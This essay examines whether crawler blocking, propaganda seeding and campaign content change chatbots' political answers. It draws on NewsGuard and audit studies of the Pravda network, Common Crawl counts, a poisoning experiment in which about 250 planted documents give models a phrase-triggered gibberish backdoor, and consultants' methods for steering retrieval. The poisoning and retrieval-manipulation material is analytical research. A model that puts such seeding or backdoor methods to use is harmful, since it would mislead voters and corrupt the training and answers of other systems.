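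The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A literature summary in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) says that base models are often relatively neutral and chat models are further left, but that the pretraining data already reflects political orientations. Most likely, pretraining gives a model a weak lean that post-training can strengthen, weaken or replace. Gemini's shift toward balanced answers between 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this explanation.

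PSG's caveat that later training may partially offset a skew is therefore too weak, because post-training can have a larger effect than the skew itself, in either direction. But a company can't correct a slant it hasn't noticed, and a general test of even-handedness could miss a gap in what a model knows about one candidate or one local dispute.

### How large a shift would matter

None of these experiments varied the political balance of a full pretraining dataset, so they can't show how much that balance must shift to change a model's answers. They do show that a small amount of text can change the answers when a model trains on little else.

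| Experiment | Added text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | As few as 6,400 state-media documents | More pro-government answers in nearly 80% of comparisons |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | 52,304 encyclopedia articles | A difference of 8.5 to 14.4 points between the two sources |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | 200 partisan examples about economics | A shift in answers on other topics too |

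The encyclopedia articles came to about 165 million tokens for the smaller Qwen model. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 is about 36,000 times as large. Changing one part in 36,000 of the web data might not have the same effect, because these models were trained on the articles all together at the end of training. In pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among recipes, computer code and millions of other political documents.

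Mixing nonpolitical examples into partisan training data weakens its effect on a model's answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on left-wing or right-wing answers about economics, then repeated the training with an equal number of nonpolitical examples added. The left-wing model's shift on other topics fell by about half, and the right-wing model's fell by more. In Dolma 3, nonpolitical documents outnumber partisan ones by about 16 to 1. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from 400 examples to trillions of tokens, but the direction of the effect is a reason to expect web data to shift a model's answers less than fine-tuning does.

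Existing datasets offer another rough comparison. Across Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile, the left's share of partisan documents ranges from 64 to 72 percent. The models trained on them mostly give answers on the same side of the eight policies. The main exception is Pythia, whose answers slightly favor restricting migration although it was trained on The Pile, the most left-leaning of the three. A difference of eight percentage points in the data evidently isn't enough to change the answers predictably, at least with measurements this noisy.

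Blocking by news outlets would probably change the overall balance by less than that. In the earlier example, where news made up a tenth of the political pages, PSG's access rates lowered the left's share from 62 percent to about 60. Balancing Dolma 3 politically would require removing about 44 percent of its left-leaning documents and no right-leaning ones. Among the largest sources in the Olmo 2 data, established news outlets supplied only 11 percent of the left-leaning documents. If the same were true throughout Dolma 3, removing all their articles would lower the left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 1.58.

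These estimates treat all documents as equally influential and average over every political subject, which could hide a larger effect on some subjects. Like state-coordinated text in CulturaX, American news could be concentrated in a few subjects that other sites rarely cover, such as a state legislature or a recent congressional race. If most of the reporting on a race came from two newspapers and only the conservative one allowed crawlers, almost everything a model learned about the race in pretraining could come from that newspaper.

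## Whether the gap can be used for political manipulation

If almost all of a model's information about a local race comes from one newspaper, someone may be able to change the model's answers just by publishing something else about the race. PSG Consulting refers to this kind of danger when it calls the largest source of training data "vulnerable to ongoing manipulation". Researchers and reporters have documented attempts at such manipulation by a pro-Russian network of websites and by American campaign consultants.

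Crawler blocking is different because nobody intends its political effect. It also matters whether an attempt reaches a chatbot through training or through retrieval.

| | Through training | Through retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends a slant | Newspapers refuse GPTBot to protect their license fees, and a dataset loses their articles | An AI company changes its search software, and its chatbot stops citing a site |
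| Somebody intends a slant | A propagandist publishes millions of pages and hopes that crawlers copy them | A candidate rewrites a campaign page so that chatbots will quote it |

PSG's warning is about training, but most of the documented successes involve retrieval. A change made through retrieval can appear within minutes, and an AI company can undo it by excluding the site it came from from its searches, whereas one made through training takes months to appear and can last until the developer trains a new model.

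### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, says the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of them in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly.

The best-known figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials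 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

The 33 percent figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and didn't separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

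For their own test in April 2025, the audit's researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8 percent, and used them to support a false claim in just four. The kind of question made a large difference:

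| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns unreliable sources instead. The researchers had asked, for example, about biological laboratories in Armenia.

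Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the low average understates how often it cited the network. Copilot gave 104 of the 416 answers and may have cited Pravda in almost a third of them. The sample is also effectively smaller than 416, because most of the chatbots answered a repeated question in nearly the same way each time.

Data voids and deliberate seeding can also work together. The researchers reason that successful seeding would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But a propagandist could choose to write about Armenian laboratories because chatbots have few sources on them, and the audit would have found the same results. The audit is good evidence that the network rarely reaches people who ask ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence of what the network was trying to do, and it can't show what the models learned in training.

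Later tests have also had mixed results. UTS (2025) describes a quick check, which its author calls anecdotal, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims as false and linked to fact-checkers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, published a larger test. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding such citations.

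A citation doesn't mean the chatbot endorsed the source, and a question about Moscow's position in peace talks might reasonably lead it to cite a Russian outlet. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure also covers state media in general, so it can't be compared with the 8 percent for Pravda sites.

Crawler blocking could most plausibly help a propagandist by creating data voids. If every reliable outlet that covered a subject blocked a chatbot's crawler, the chatbot would find no reliable articles on it, even though they existed. But the voids in the audit came from a lack of mainstream coverage, and the researchers didn't check whether blocking had caused any of them. Since Perplexity partly replaces a lost reliable outlet with others, blocking should create voids mainly on subjects that only one or two reliable outlets cover.

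### Propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, counted 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. It attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file and its sitemap, a list of page addresses that makes copying easy. The finding fits PSG's account of unreliable sites.

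Still, 40,000 pages is a tiny part of the archive. Waight and colleagues found nearly 80 times that many state-coordinated documents in the Chinese part of a single dataset. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its own tests don't justify that much confidence.

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the openings of articles and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 story by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before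 the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't test those.

A model that can complete RT's story might still describe the story's claims as false when a user asks about them, so the ability to recite an article also doesn't show that a model will present its claims as true.

Common Crawl misses some propaganda for technical reasons. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, use JavaScript to load their text. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved those pages empty.

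Developers can also remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its Russian-language data. Such a list can't catch sites that nobody has identified yet, but 190 known addresses are easy to filter out.

### The planted-document experiment

DFRLab also cites an experiment that makes seeding look alarmingly easy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on data that included planted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The largest model needed no more of them than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

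The experiment is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Many people had assumed this was necessary, which would make an attack on a large model impractical. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 articles could make a chatbot more conservative or more friendly to Russia.

A rare phrase appears in almost no training documents except the planted ones, so the model learns how to respond to it from those. On a subject such as immigration, a few hundred planted documents would have to outweigh a vast number of others, many of which contradict one another. The hidden fault also did not change the model's ordinary answers, which are the ones a propagandist wants to change.

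The fault may not last, either, since a similar one slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. That result casts doubt on DFRLab's statement that a full retraining is the only fix. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the behavior studied as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It adds that an attacker would have to get the documents into a developer's dataset and design an attack that survives post-training.

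In the experiments that did change models' political answers, researchers gave the models the partisan text in a concentrated dose after pretraining. Waight and colleagues also used at least 25 times as many documents.

An obscure subject might be more vulnerable. A first-time candidate for a state legislature may have only a handful of pages online, so the training data would contain almost as few other mentions of the name as it did of the phrase in the experiment. A few hundred planted articles could supply most of what a model learns about that person, assuming they survived filtering. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

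### Campaigns in the 2026 midterms

American candidates found they could influence chatbots more quickly by changing the pages the chatbots retrieve. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (Thompson and Hsu, 2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended Lloyd's opponent and cited her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a question-and-answer page on the campaign website, the chatbot favored Lloyd.

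Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund that reviews how chatbots describe a candidate. The tool recommended improving the campaign website and the candidate's presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, and posting on Reddit. Chatbots' answers often vary, so one answer from before the change and one from after don't prove that the new page made the difference. Caucus AI, a company that studies political uses of chatbots, tested speed more directly and found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer.

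People in the business disagree with outside experts about how reliably this works. Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told Thompson and Hsu that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control. Haines has a product to promote, and Lloyd's own comment that the work never stops suggests that Noveck is at least partly right.

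Republicans have received similar offers. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates convincing chatbots to respond to voters with campaign promotion* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a presentation that the Texas firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, content on YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and the story doesn't establish that it accepted the plan.

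Some of this is ordinary campaigning. A candidate who posts a clear housing policy makes a chatbot's answer more accurate, and users who see the campaign's website among the sources can take that into account. Paid placements are more troubling because a user may mistake an advertisement on a well-known site for independent reporting. Neither method depends on center-left newspapers blocking crawlers, and either party can use both.

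Dewey Square Group, which did the counting for PSG, also helps clients audit how accessible their websites are to chatbots, according to Thompson and Hsu. Tim Chambers told them that clients were thinking about rebuilding their sites "for machines as much as for humans". The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the problem its research describes.

Free Systems' *Inside AI’s election news diet* gives the best picture of the sources chatbots used before the election. For the last 18 days of the campaign, the researchers asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources.

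About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude hardly ever cited either kind of site, and more than half of its citations were to news. A candidate who rewrites a campaign page may therefore influence GPT's answers but barely affect Claude's.

The news outlets that the models cited most also show how text gets around crawler blocking. GPT most often cited the Associated Press, which has a license with OpenAI. Claude most often cited Yahoo, which republishes articles from many other outlets. Grok's most cited outlet was the *New York Times*, although BuzzStream had found that the *Times* blocks every AI crawler on its list. Gemini's was PBS. These results would be surprising if blocking had left the chatbots with mostly conservative and unreliable sources. The audit counted sources and didn't check whether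 anyone had planted content in them, so it can't show how often campaigns succeeded.

Ordinary chatbot errors may have misled more voters than manipulation has. Before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote were inaccurate, according to Thompson and Hsu. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals, which can happen without anyone planting false information.

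### Source choices inside AI companies

Kate Klonick, a law professor, and Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, think outside manipulators get too much of the attention. In *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), they argue that AI companies reshape what people read through routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain and buy. Users can't see or contest those decisions.

Their clearest example is Reddit. The analytics company Promptwatch found that Reddit supplied 3.83 percent of ChatGPT's search citations from mid-July to early August 2026, one of the largest shares of any site. On August 8, ChatGPT changed how it sends out searches. By August 14 Reddit's share was below 1 percent, and over the next few days it averaged 0.52 percent, 86 percent below its earlier level. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Outside analysts spent weeks investigating a similar drop in September 2025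 and suspected that a small change to Google Search had contributed.

Among the consultants, CampSight recommended posting on Reddit, and Visigent claimed in a presentation that chatbots give Reddit disproportionate weight. But Reddit posts that a campaign made in July could have lost most of their effect on ChatGPT by mid-August.

Klonick and DiResta's second example is Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. It appears to have stopped updating its articles on April 24, 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review that August. By one estimate, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. Wikipedia also contains errors, but anyone can see who changed an article and dispute the change, which gives some protection against the quick edits that Caucus AI tested.

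Their third example concerns training data. In August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale wasn't final when they wrote. They worry that models will learn how businesses work from failed companies, because healthy companies don't sell their email.

The argument is persuasive about scale, because a campaign can change an answer about one candidate, while a single decision at OpenAI can change the sources behind answers to hundreds of millions of people. But none of the three examples is about politics, and Klonick and DiResta don't measure whether the answers became more slanted or less accurate. ChatGPT may have replaced Reddit with better sources. Their evidence shows that companies have more power over sources than outsiders do, but it doesn't show that the companies' decisions do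 more harm.

An owner can also use that power on purpose. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia achieves its goal as long as Elon Musk finds its sources and conclusions palatable. Euronews (2026) reports on a Policy Genome study that asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English, and the researchers caught it censoring itself. A government with this kind of influence over an AI company can shape a chatbot's answers without flooding the web with articles.

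### Whether slanted answers change minds

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and colleagues, tested whether politically slanted chatbots change people's opinions or decisions. About 300 Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without knowing which kind it was. Those with a slanted chatbot were more likely to move toward its position than those with the neutral one, even when that position went against their party.

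Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot ended up less supportive of a conservative position than Republicans who talked to the neutral one. The estimated effect was −0.79, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time if the two chatbots had the same effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to −0.1, so the direction is fairly clear, but the true effect could be substantial or close to zero.

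The neutral chatbot changed opinions too. On topics where the liberal position was at issue, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. The researchers suggest that people don't have firm party positions on little-known issues, so their views depend on which aspect comes up and even a balanced explanation can change them.

Only about 6 percent of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so most of the influence must have come through ordinary conversation. Knowing how chatbots work may offer some protection. According to a Hoover Institution conference summary, participants with above-average interest in or knowledge of LLMs appeared less likely to change their minds.

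*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) comes closer to a real election because it studied the political lean of existing models. Participants talked with LLMs about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and afterward leaned more toward Biden. Some Trump supporters and neutral participants who shifted toward Biden said they appreciated the models' insights. The study measured participants' views after the conversation, so it doesn't show how they would have voted weeks later.

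These experiments make it plausible that a slanted chatbot could affect an election, but the size of the effect would depend on how many voters use one. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship told Reuters that about 25 percent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. That would be roughly 60 million people. Caucus AI had estimated in July that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI.

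If slanted answers shifted the margin between two candidates by four percentage points among the people who asked, the overall margin would move by one point under Hickey's figure and by about 0.3 points under Caucus AI's. Only the larger shift could change the result of a race that one candidate would otherwise win by half a point.
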